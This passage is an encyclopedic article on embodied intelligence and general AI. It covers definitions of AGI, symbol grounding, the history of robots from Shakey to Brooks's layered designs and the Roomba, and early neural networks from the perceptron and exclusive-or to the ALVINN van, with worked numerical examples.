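# Embodied Intelligence and Neural Networks as Routes to General AI, and the Case for Cautious Expectations

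## What embodiment, grounding and general AI mean

Embodied intelligence is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies machines with bodies, meaning robots that move, handle objects and learn from what happens. Some researchers in the field think machines will reach general intelligence this way, using neural networks (programs made of many simple adjustable units) to learn. Many of them also think it will take longer than companies and investors expect. Their opponents start with language, mathematics and reasoning, and add a body later or not at all.

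Both approaches are older than the term "artificial intelligence". At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed judging a machine by its conversation, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked where research should begin. He wrote that many people would choose a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought "both approaches should be tried".

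Turing had a practical reason for wanting a machine that learns. He guessed that a program able to hold a conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, some sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. It seemed quicker to write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped contained little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then educate it. Turing argued that the machine would not need legs or even eyes, because Helen Keller's education had succeeded once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. The example supports his argument less than he wanted, because Keller, though deaf and blind, could feel the words her teacher spelled into her hands.

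### Two senses of general AI

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do the full range of tasks people can do. Researchers disagree about whether that range includes physical tasks.

In the narrower sense, only cognitive tasks count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of a score on which 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Motor skill and touch earn no points because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or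 sensors".

The wider sense adds physical work. Its best-known test comes from Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, who asked for a machine that could walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had already combined intellectual and physical tasks in 1970, when he predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls the ultimate goal of such work "Physical AGI".

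A system could satisfy the narrower definition and fail the wider one badly. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes a hypothetical machine that scores 95% on cognitive tests but has no motor control or sense of touch and cannot find its way around a real place. The two definitions are not cleanly separated, though. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, compares AI systems with ordinary adults on ten cognitive faculties, and one of these, "generation", covers motor movements as well as speech and text. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an earlier DeepMind framework, *Levels of AGI*, held that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality.

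*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that *Levels of AGI* set physical tasks aside without explaining why, though they are no harder to measure than mental ones, and that ranking mental tasks above physical ones is a judgement about which work has value. OpenAI's charter shows why this objection has force. It defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Whether a system without a body could meet that standard depends on how much of the economy's work is physical and on who decides what is valuable.

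In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he also thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

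Whether general AI needs a body depends partly on how it is defined. If it must be able to do physical tasks such as making coffee, it needs a body almost by definition, and we learn little about intelligence from that. If it must do only cognitive tasks, the hard question is whether a system must have acted in the physical world to reason well about causes, for example, or to understand what words mean. That question remains even if physical tasks are included, because a program might learn everything from text, video and simulation before it is given a robot body.

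### Situated, embodied and grounded

In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguished between being situated and being embodied, two ideas that people often confuse. A robot is *situated* if it responds to the world as it currently is rather than working from an abstract description. It is *embodied* if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions have immediate feedback on its own sensations. An airline reservation system is situated because its answers change every second as seats sell, but it is not embodied because it interacts with the world only through messages. The spray-painting robots of the time were embodied because they had to correct for gravity as the arm moved, but they were not situated because they ran through a programmed series of motions without perceiving the object in front of them.

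Thirty-five years later Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gave an example of each of the four combinations:

| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Not situated** | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot thrown into the air that senses only its own motion, and moves its limbs to stop spinning before a net catches it |
| **Situated** | A robot face that talks with a person and answers with fitting words, tone and expression | A warehouse robot that avoids people and vehicles, and follows a light push on its handle however heavy its load |

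The robot face has a physical presence, but Brooks calls it "not really embodied" because nothing it does involves pushing, lifting or being pushed. By that standard, Turing's second programme is hardly embodied either, since he proposed sense organs and a teacher but no limbs. In 1950 he offered a choice between abstract problems and a perceived world. The demand for a body that acts on the world came later.

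Brooks uses the distinction to criticize current robotics. He thinks companies now train robots to walk and use their hands by methods that ignore forces and inertia, which makes the robots merely situated, "just apps with legs and arms". His own company makes the warehouse robot in the table, so he has a stake in the argument.

Other writers define embodiment more loosely. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define it as spatial presence in the physical world, which would include the robot face. Some researchers speak of "virtual embodiment" when a program controls a simulated body in simulated physics. Brooks's stricter definition is more useful for testing whether bodies matter, because it specifies what a body is supposed to provide, namely immediate physical feedback from one's own actions.

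*Grounding* is the link between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it stands for. Someone who has only read about kettles can say that a boiling one is hot, but someone who has touched one can connect the word "hot" to the pain of a burn. A dictionary cannot provide this link because it explains words only with other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

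Touching the kettle grounds a word through a body, but a word might also be grounded without one. If a program deletes a file, then tries to open it and fails, it has connected the word "deleted" to the result of its own action, even though it has no body. Ma and Narayanan base their argument on cases like this. They define intelligence by four traits: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction does not need grounding, while the other three traits need an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions. That environment can be digital, so they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

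Whether general AI needs a body depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Some object that only a body gives physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan reply that this may be true, but that intelligence does not need physical intuition. Anyone who counts making coffee as part of general intelligence will disagree, and Ma and Narayanan accept that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Whether language models, the networks behind chatbots, get any grounding from text alone is a separate dispute with its own literature.

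### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the *weights*, and adds up the results. Take a single unit with two inputs, 1 and 0.5, which might be readings from two sensors on a small robot. The weights are 0.4 and −0.2, and the output sets the speed of a wheel:

0.4 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3

Suppose the right speed was 1. The output is off by 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Training needs a single number for how bad this is, and a common choice is half the squared error, here 0.245. Calculus then gives the *gradient*, the rate at which that number changes as each weight changes. For this unit it equals the error times the input: −0.7 × 1 = −0.7 for the first weight and −0.7 × 0.5 = −0.35 for the second. Both are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error. The training program moves each weight a small way against its gradient,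 and the size of the move depends on a chosen *learning rate*, here 0.1:

0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.47

−0.2 + 0.1 × 0.35 = −0.165

With the same inputs, the unit now gives 0.47 − 0.0825 = 0.3875, which is closer to 1. The first weight moved twice as far because its input was twice as large and so had twice the influence on the error. Each further step on this example removes an eighth of the remaining error, so the output is about 0.82 after ten steps.

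Useful networks have many layers of such units and train on many examples, so that no single example dictates the weights. Each unit also passes its sum through a further function. In the oldest designs this was a threshold function, which gave 1 if the sum was large enough and 0 otherwise. Modern networks mostly use functions that slope, because training adjusts the weights by following a gradient. A procedure called backpropagation calculates each weight's share of the error, working backwards from the output layer by layer. The basic unit has changed little, and Brooks traces the recent successes of AI to linear threshold systems that researchers had developed by 1960.

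In a robot, the network is usually a *policy*, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The two main ways of training a policy differ in where corrections come from.

In *imitation learning*, the target is a person's action. Someone performs the task, often by steering the robot from a distance, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. If the 1 in the example above was the wheel speed that a human driver chose, the calculation was a step of imitation learning. Copying a person is difficult even though the arithmetic is simple. From 1999 to 2004, Brooks led a research programme on teaching humanoid robots by imitation. His *Interesting Stuff for Download* lists problems from that programme, including knowing which parts of a behaviour to copy, translating movements from one body to another, and recognising success.

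In *reinforcement learning*, a robot tries an action and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Nobody tells the robot which action is right. Turing described the principle in 1950. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox to count as a real success. The name comes from Donald Michie's 1963 work on a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses.

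Turing also saw that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of them. He wrote that a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". His remedy was to let the teacher also give instructions in a language. Imitation avoids the problem by providing a target at every moment, but it limits the pupil to what the demonstrator did, whereas trial and error can find actions that no demonstrator showed.

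### Three claims

People who argue for embodied intelligence often make three claims at once: that a body is necessary for general intelligence, that work on bodies is a practical way to achieve it, and that expectations should be modest. These claims are independent and need different evidence.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for a generally intelligent agent, because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body and human abilities evolved continuously from those of other animals. This shows that bodies and intelligence go together in animals, but not that they must in machines, because evolution could not have built a mind without a body. Ma and Narayanan make much the same reply, and treat survival as one very hard goal among others that might require intelligence. Earlier, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni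 argued against Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, and experiments in them cost less.

One can deny that general AI requires a body and still think embodiment is the more promising route. Ma and Narayanan, for example, concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. According to *China's Embodied AI* by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, China similarly backs embodied AI as a path to general AI, as well as for commercial reasons, while recognising that there are other paths.

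Brooks recounts that Turing, in a 1948 report, recommended building a "brain" more or less without a body and trying it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Turing thought that building a whole machine with a body was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he dismissed it as too slow and impractical. The advice has held up for mathematics, at least. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to figures that the AGI Society reproduces.

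People can have modest expectations of general AI without taking a view on embodiment. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a DeepLearning.AI essay, argues on financial grounds that society should recalibrate its expectations, because hype could inflate an investment bubble and interest in the field would collapse along with it.

Three people deciding whether to pay for a robotics laboratory could each hold exactly one of the three claims. A neuroscientist is sure that general intelligence needs a body, but expects AI without a body to design a good one within three years, and so would spend the money on software. A robot maker thinks robots are the quickest way to general AI, also within three years, but accepts that a program without a body might get there too. An economist has no opinion about bodies and expects every approach to slow down when investors lose patience.

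A single bodiless system with the full range of human cognitive abilities would refute the claim that general AI, in the narrower sense, requires embodiment, but no number of failed bodiless systems could prove it. Testing the practical claim means comparing what each approach has achieved for the time and money spent. Modest expectations can be tested only where someone has committed to a date, as Brooks has in predicting that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

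## Robots with maps and robots without them, 1966 to 2003

### Shakey

Shakey, a wheeled cabinet with a television camera on top, was the first mobile robot that reasoned about its own actions. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on it from 1966 to 1972. According to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, the robot could carry out tasks that required planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects.

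Shakey worked in four stages: sense, model, plan, act. A camera and a laser range finder scanned the room, and a program looked for the edges of walls and blocks. The program used these edges to build a model of the room, made up of statements such as "box 1 is in room A" and "the door between A and B is open". Before the robot moved, SRI's planner, STRIPS, searched for a series of actions that would achieve the goal. Each action's description listed what must be true beforehand and what the action would make true or false. To push a box from room A to room B, for example, the robot must be next to the box and the door must be open. Afterwards "the box is in A" is false and "the box is in B" is true. The planner began with the goal, found an action that would achieve it, and treated any unmet condition of that action as a new goal, until every remaining condition was already true in the model.

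In October 1969, according to the page *1967* on the website Cyberneticzoo, the researchers told Shakey to push a box off a platform. Shakey had no arm and could not climb, so it pushed a ramp against the platform, drove up it and shoved the box off.

This was impressive but very slow. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Shakey the robot* (1998) that on "a very good day" Shakey could make and carry out such a plan over a period of hours. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) explains that Shakey and similar robots spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model rather than planning, even though they ran on the largest computers available and in rooms that researchers had partly prepared for them.

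Shakey was also brittle, because the planner worked only from the model and any mistake in the model carried over into the plan. The rooms rarely changed. Sometimes a "gremlin" moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey could not see this happen, and at best its program discovered the change later, if it affected the current step. The Cart, a robot at Stanford University, failed when the sun moved, because the moving shadows disrupted its estimate of its position. Researchers had assumed they could solve the problem for a still world first and then extend the solution to a changing one. Brooks reports that nobody ever did this with these early robots.

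Programmers still use A*, the route-finding method that SRI developed for Shakey. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) call the robot a seminal contribution to AI.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications from AI researchers. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the Council published his survey together with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

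Lighthill approved of automation with a practical purpose and of computer models of the brain. He criticized the work meant to connect them, which he called "Building Robots", meaning machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. Robots needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Hand-eye coordination was extremely hard to engineer, even at a level that an octopus can learn.

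Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, it has a hundred possible two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. Programs worked well only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow problem. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever". Meanwhile, respected scientists were writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

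In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill debated the psychologist Richard Gregory, Donald Michie of Edinburgh, and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Michie had a working but narrow counterexample in Freddy, a robot built by his group that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

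McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, which is how problems are structured and what information it takes to solve them, whether the solver is an animal or a machine. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made a similar point in the published volume. McCarthy also attacked one of Lighthill's best examples, that conventional engineering could already land an aircraft more reliably than a pilot. McCarthy answered that this system had radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would require AI. He added that driving a car in ordinary surroundings would be harder still.

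McCarthy accepted some of the criticism. Inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed, and he wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He himself had bet £250 that a program would play much better chess by 1978, and he lost.

The report damaged British AI research badly. A much later overview in its online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and at the Council that lasted almost a decade. The next major initiative followed a review in September 1982.

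Lighthill's survey was a fairly good forecast. He refused to look beyond 2000 and said it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that learned and organised large amounts of knowledge before then, and none appeared. He was wrong about some narrower tasks. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Even where he was right about the timing, the research was not necessarily a poor investment, since reaching a goal in thirty years may require working on it throughout that time.

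### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described a pattern in these disappointments. It was comparatively easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox, because people find draughts harder than perceiving and moving.

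His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the large parts of the brain that do this work so well that we do not notice any effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because we are not yet good at it, so it is easier for a machine to outperform us.

Brooks developed the same argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990). Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded from these dates that language and reasoning must be "rather simple" once a creature can move about and react. One could also conclude that AI researchers should perhaps start with symbols, since evolution sped up when it reached them. Brooks replied that robots built around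 symbols performed worse than robots without them.

Both readings assume that evolution takes longer to solve harder problems, which is doubtful. Language was not a goal of evolution, and it may have come late because it needed a large brain or a particular kind of social life, not because it was easy or hard to evolve.

Moravec's paradox implies that machines should master formal reasoning before everyday physical skills, but it does not give a date for either. Moravec thought that cheaper computing would close the gap and that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. If anything, the paradox suggests that reasoning does not need a body, because its examples of easy tasks are ones that programs without bodies had already performed. The order is only approximate, since neural networks could recognise objects in photographs years before any program did research mathematics.

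### A robot built in layers

Brooks began building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. He dropped the central model and the planner and divided the control program into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. He got the simplest layer working first, then added others on top without changing it. He called this the *subsumption architecture*, because a higher layer subsumes, or takes in, the behaviour of the layers below.

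His first such robot, Allen, had three layers. It used sonar to measure distance by echoes, and odometry to estimate from the turning of its wheels how far it had travelled.

The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. Suppose a person stands half a metre in front of the robot and a wall is one metre to its left. In arbitrary units, the person pushes it backwards with strength 1/0.5² = 4, and the wall pushes it to the right with strength 1/1² = 1. The program added the pushes, and if the total was large enough, the robot moved in the resulting direction, here mostly backwards and slightly to the right. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly in front of it as it drove forward. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then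 scurried away.

The next layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it chose a random direction and added it to the pushes from the obstacles. If the random choice was a pull of strength 3 to the right, the total in the example would be 4 backwards and 4 to the right, and the robot would leave diagonally. This total replaced the command from the avoidance layer, but the stopping reflex worked as before.

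The top layer explored by using the sonar to look for a distant place and choosing a heading towards it, which replaced the random direction. The robot still veered off course around obstacles, so the top layer used odometry to measure where the robot had gone and corrected the heading.

The layers were networks of *finite state machines*, simple devices that switch between a few internal states when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines sent each other small numbers along wires. A higher layer could override a lower one by sending its own message along one of the lower layer's wires, which Brooks called *suppression*. This blocked the wire's original messages for two clock ticks. In most of the robots a tick was 0.04 seconds, so a higher layer had to repeat its message at least every 0.08 seconds to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer took over again. A higher layer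 could also block a wire without replacing its messages, which Brooks called *inhibition*.

Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, had more layers. The lowest made it stand, and the next made it walk without sensing anything. Further layers used force sensors to adapt its steps to rough ground, and whiskers to lift its feet over obstacles. The highest used infrared sensors to detect a person's warmth and follow the person. No part of the program stored the position of the body, or even of a whole leg.

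Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Its behaviours exchanged no messages. The behaviour that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm started to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would take it and draw back as if it had found the can. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, but it performed the whole job, from the search to the return, only once, in a final demonstration. The chips in its computer worked loose on average at least once every fifteen minutes.

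### Connecting symbols to the world

Brooks generalized from these robots to the *physical grounding hypothesis*, which holds that to build an intelligent system "it is necessary to have its representations grounded in the physical world". He required the system to have sensors and motors, and ruled out typed input and output. The hypothesis is therefore a version of the claim that a body is necessary for general intelligence. His evidence was much narrower than this claim. Some robots could walk, avoid people and fetch cans without a central model, but that does little to show whether a program could reason without a body. Brooks agreed that evidence would have to settle the hypothesis.

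In "Intelligence without Representation", which he finished in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks argued that AI researchers had divided intelligence into the wrong parts. One group studied vision and another planning, and each assumed the other would supply the symbols it needed. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him as writing that human-level intelligence was too little understood for anyone to know the right parts. He proposed instead to build complete but simple creatures, test them in the real world, and add abilities gradually. He found that such creatures did not need an explicit model, because the world was "its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail.

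Critics took Brooks to mean that a robot should store no information about the world. He rejected this reading. He opposed central models and explicit goals, but he allowed partial models that served a particular task. A later robot, Toto, built a map. Each landmark it found activated a small piece of the network, which linked to the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concluded that Brooks's robots contained about as much representation as traditional AI, and that he had abandoned central control rather than representation.

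In his 1990 paper on symbol grounding, Harnad started from meaning instead of robots. He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each meaningless string of characters is defined only by other meaningless strings. He argued that a computer that handles symbols only by their shapes is in the same position.

In Harnad's remedy, a system would first keep copies of what its sensors received, so that it could tell one thing from another. It would then learn which features all horses share and other things lack, and attach the name "horse" to whatever had those features. Once it had some names, it could learn others from words alone. If it could already recognise horses and stripes, it could use the description "a horse with stripes" to identify a zebra it had never seen. Harnad proposed neural networks for the second step, because they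 can learn from examples which features separate one category from another.

Brooks's and Harnad's programmes were complementary. Brooks had robots in contact with the world, but people wrote their behaviours by hand, and a footnote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* describes his approach as "completely unrelated" to neural networks. Harnad's programme had a role for learning but no robot. Brooks listed the automatic construction of new behaviours among the problems his approach had to solve soon. One six-legged robot in his laboratory learned to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, after about twenty trials per leg, using a switch on its belly as a penalty signal. But it learned only when to use behaviours that people had already written. An attempt to produce new ones by simulated evolution failed. Other researchers were already developing learned neural control, which offered a way to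 create new behaviours automatically.

### Tasks that need concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, doubted that Brooks's method could be extended from insect-like behaviour to human intelligence. He read Brooks as claiming that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh used "concept" to mean, roughly, the ability to recognise what different things have in common and to use it in new thoughts. For example, someone with the concept "red" can understand that an apple, a wall or a car might be red.

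Kirsh accepted that a creature could do a surprising amount without concepts. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the player can see whether a piece fits, and a correct move never spoils a later one, so the player need not think ahead. Other activities depend on things that nobody can see at the time. Kirsh's examples included predicting what other people will do, taking precautions, following advice from someone with a different viewpoint, and working out how much paper will wrap a parcel. Pouring tea might need only the kind of control that Herbert had, but serving it requires knowing how many guests are coming, finding enough cups and arranging the tray so that it survives the walk to the parlour.

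Kirsh also expected trouble with generalization to new objects. A behaviour that finds a drink can by its red streak and shiny curved surface would not find a coffee cup. The engineer must add another layer for cups, and perhaps another for cups with handles. A robot with a more abstract description of shapes could treat cans and cups alike as things to grasp. Kirsh thought that any plausible household robot would need symbols at least some of the time.

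Some researchers were already putting a traditional planner on top of reactive layers. Brooks thought this only postponed the planner's problems, and he denied that he secretly favoured such a hybrid. He believed his approach could "cover the whole story", including human thought. He wrote elsewhere that it was unfair to demand everything at once, because an elephant has intelligence worth studying even though it does not play chess. Toto was a partial answer to Kirsh, because it could travel to a landmark out of sight and find its place again after getting lost. But planning for guests requires much more than remembering a corridor, and Brooks admitted that nobody could yet say whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems.

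Robotics in the 1990s largely supported Kirsh, as many roboticists adopted hybrid designs that combined fast reactions with a higher-level planner. Faster computers and better methods for handling uncertain measurements also revived the sense-model-plan-act approach. In 2005 Stanley, a car from Stanford that continually mapped the ground ahead, drove itself more than 200 kilometres across the Mojave Desert. Its success counts against Brooks's view that explicit models were a mistake, but not against his demand that researchers test robots in the real world. Neural networks later weakened Kirsh's argument too, because they can learn useful abstractions without anyone writing them down as symbols.

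### Cog and the cleaning robots

Brooks tried to answer the question about human intelligence directly in 1993, when he and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. They hypothesized that human-level intelligence requires interacting with people over a long time, as infants do. They reasoned that if Cog looked and moved somewhat like a person, people would treat it like one, and it could learn from them.

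The team built Cog with a head, a trunk, two arms, and cameras for eyes. It learned to reach towards objects it could see. With arms driven by simulated oscillating neurons, it could turn a crank, use a saw and play a drum. In a later experiment, Cog tapped objects and tracked which parts of the image moved together, which helped it separate an object from its background. This was a small but real benefit of having a body, because a still picture does not show which parts move together.

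None of this came close to what an infant learns. The team had planned to give Cog legs, a flexible spine, working hands and a sense of touch, but never completed the humanoid. Work had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. Minsky had objected that the team should have simulated Cog in software. The ten years of work on Cog are evidence that a humanoid body was not a quick route to general intelligence with the methods of the 1990s, but they do not show whether a body is necessary, because Cog lacked much of the body and nearly all of the learning that the hypothesis called for.

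The simpler robots had more commercial success. Brooks co-founded iRobot (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) with Colin Angle, who had built Genghis as a student, and Helen Greiner. In 2002 iRobot began selling the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that went on to sell tens of millions of units. The first model had no map. It drove in spirals, followed walls, and turned away when it bumped into something. This method suits floor cleaning because mistakes do little harm, and the robot will probably cross a missed patch on another pass. In 2015 iRobot added a camera and a map to its most expensive model, which could then clean in straight rows and, after recharging, resume where it had stopped.

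## Neural networks take over robot control, 1958 to 2021

### The perceptron

People wrote the behaviours of Shakey, Genghis and the Roomba by hand. Research on neural networks, which might let robots learn their behaviour from examples instead, began before any of these machines existed. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the *perceptron*, a machine that learned to sort images. The version described in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* filled a room and had 400 light sensors. Fixed wiring connected the sensors to a layer of simple detectors, and adjustable weights connected the detectors to the output. When the output was wrong, the machine changed these weights slightly.

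Claims about the perceptron went far beyond what it had demonstrated. Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's bulletin that a machine would soon perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". That July the New York Times reported that the Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration behind the story, a computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

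In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved that such machines had strict limits. The best-known example of a function these machines cannot calculate is *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A robot with a left and a right bumper should turn if one bumper touches something, reverse if both do, and carry on if neither does. The unit that controls turning must therefore calculate exclusive-or.

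Write x₁ and x₂ for the two bumpers, with 1 for contact and 0 for none. A single unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and turns the robot if the total is zero or more. *Limitations & Breakthroughs*, a set of university lecture slides, lists what the four cases require:

- Neither bumper touches: b < 0
- Only the left touches: w₁ + b ≥ 0
- Only the right touches: w₂ + b ≥ 0
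- Both touch: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two conditions for a single contact gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Since b is negative, subtracting one b makes the total larger, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero. But the condition for both bumpers requires it to be below zero, so no weights meet all the conditions and training cannot succeed.

A second layer solves the problem. Unit A responds if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least zero, and unit B responds if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is at least zero. The output unit then turns the robot if A − B − 0.5 is at least zero.

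| Left bumper | Right bumper | A (at least one) | B (both) | Turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of *parity*, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the book's general theorem is that a perceptron can calculate the parity of n inputs only if at least one of its detectors examines all n of them. With 400 light sensors, at least one detector would have to be connected to all of them. This seriously weakened the hope that a machine could judge a whole image by adding up evidence from many small patches.

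Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* made neural networks unpopular for a time, according to Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*. The book was reputed to prove more than it did. Its proofs covered machines with one layer of adjustable weights, and Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that more layers would not help much. Minsky later joked that the book was "often cited but never read", a remark Liu (2023) quotes in *Reading Perceptrons*.

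### Training more than one layer

Researchers in 1969 could design a two-layer network for exclusive-or by hand, as above, but they lacked a good way to train one. When the output is wrong, the trainer knows what it should have been, but not what A and B should have been.

Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, solved this by using units whose output changes gradually with their input and passing the error back from the output. If the output is too low and A feeds into it through a weight of 0.5, raising A by 0.1 would add 0.05 to the output unit's sum, so A should have been higher. B, which feeds in through a weight of −0.5, should have been lower. The training program treats these corrections as errors for A and B, and adjusts the weights that feed into them in the same way. People no longer had to decide what the units in the middle should detect.

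### A van that learned to steer

One of the first robots to benefit was a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Pomerleau (1989), *ALVINN*, describes the network that steered it. ALVINN had 1,217 inputs: 960 from a camera image of 30 by 32 points, 256 from a laser range finder, and one that recorded whether the road had just looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. One passed the light-or-dark signal on to the next step, and the other 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction with the strongest output.

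Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images, because filming real roads in every condition seemed impractical. The program that drew them randomly varied nearly 200 settings, including the road's width and curvature and the size of shadows. After half an hour of training, the network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the campus woods in sunny autumn weather. A conventional vision program at the same university drove the path twice as fast on a more powerful computer, but it had taken many months to develop and tune.

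When the artificial images showed roads that curved less than the real one, the network failed at a sharp bend. Pomerleau therefore turned to imitation learning and published the results in 1991 in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The new network used only the camera and had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, with just under 5,000 weights between them. A person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to match the steering. The network could then drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

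A network trained to copy a good driver gets no examples of steering back to the middle of the road, because the driver stays there. After a small error, the network is in a situation its examples don't cover, so it is likely to make a larger one. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the road at each step and never recovers. On a drive of 100 steps, it will spend about five steps off the road on average. If it could recover at once, the average would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the average for the network that never recovers, but only doubles it for the one that does.

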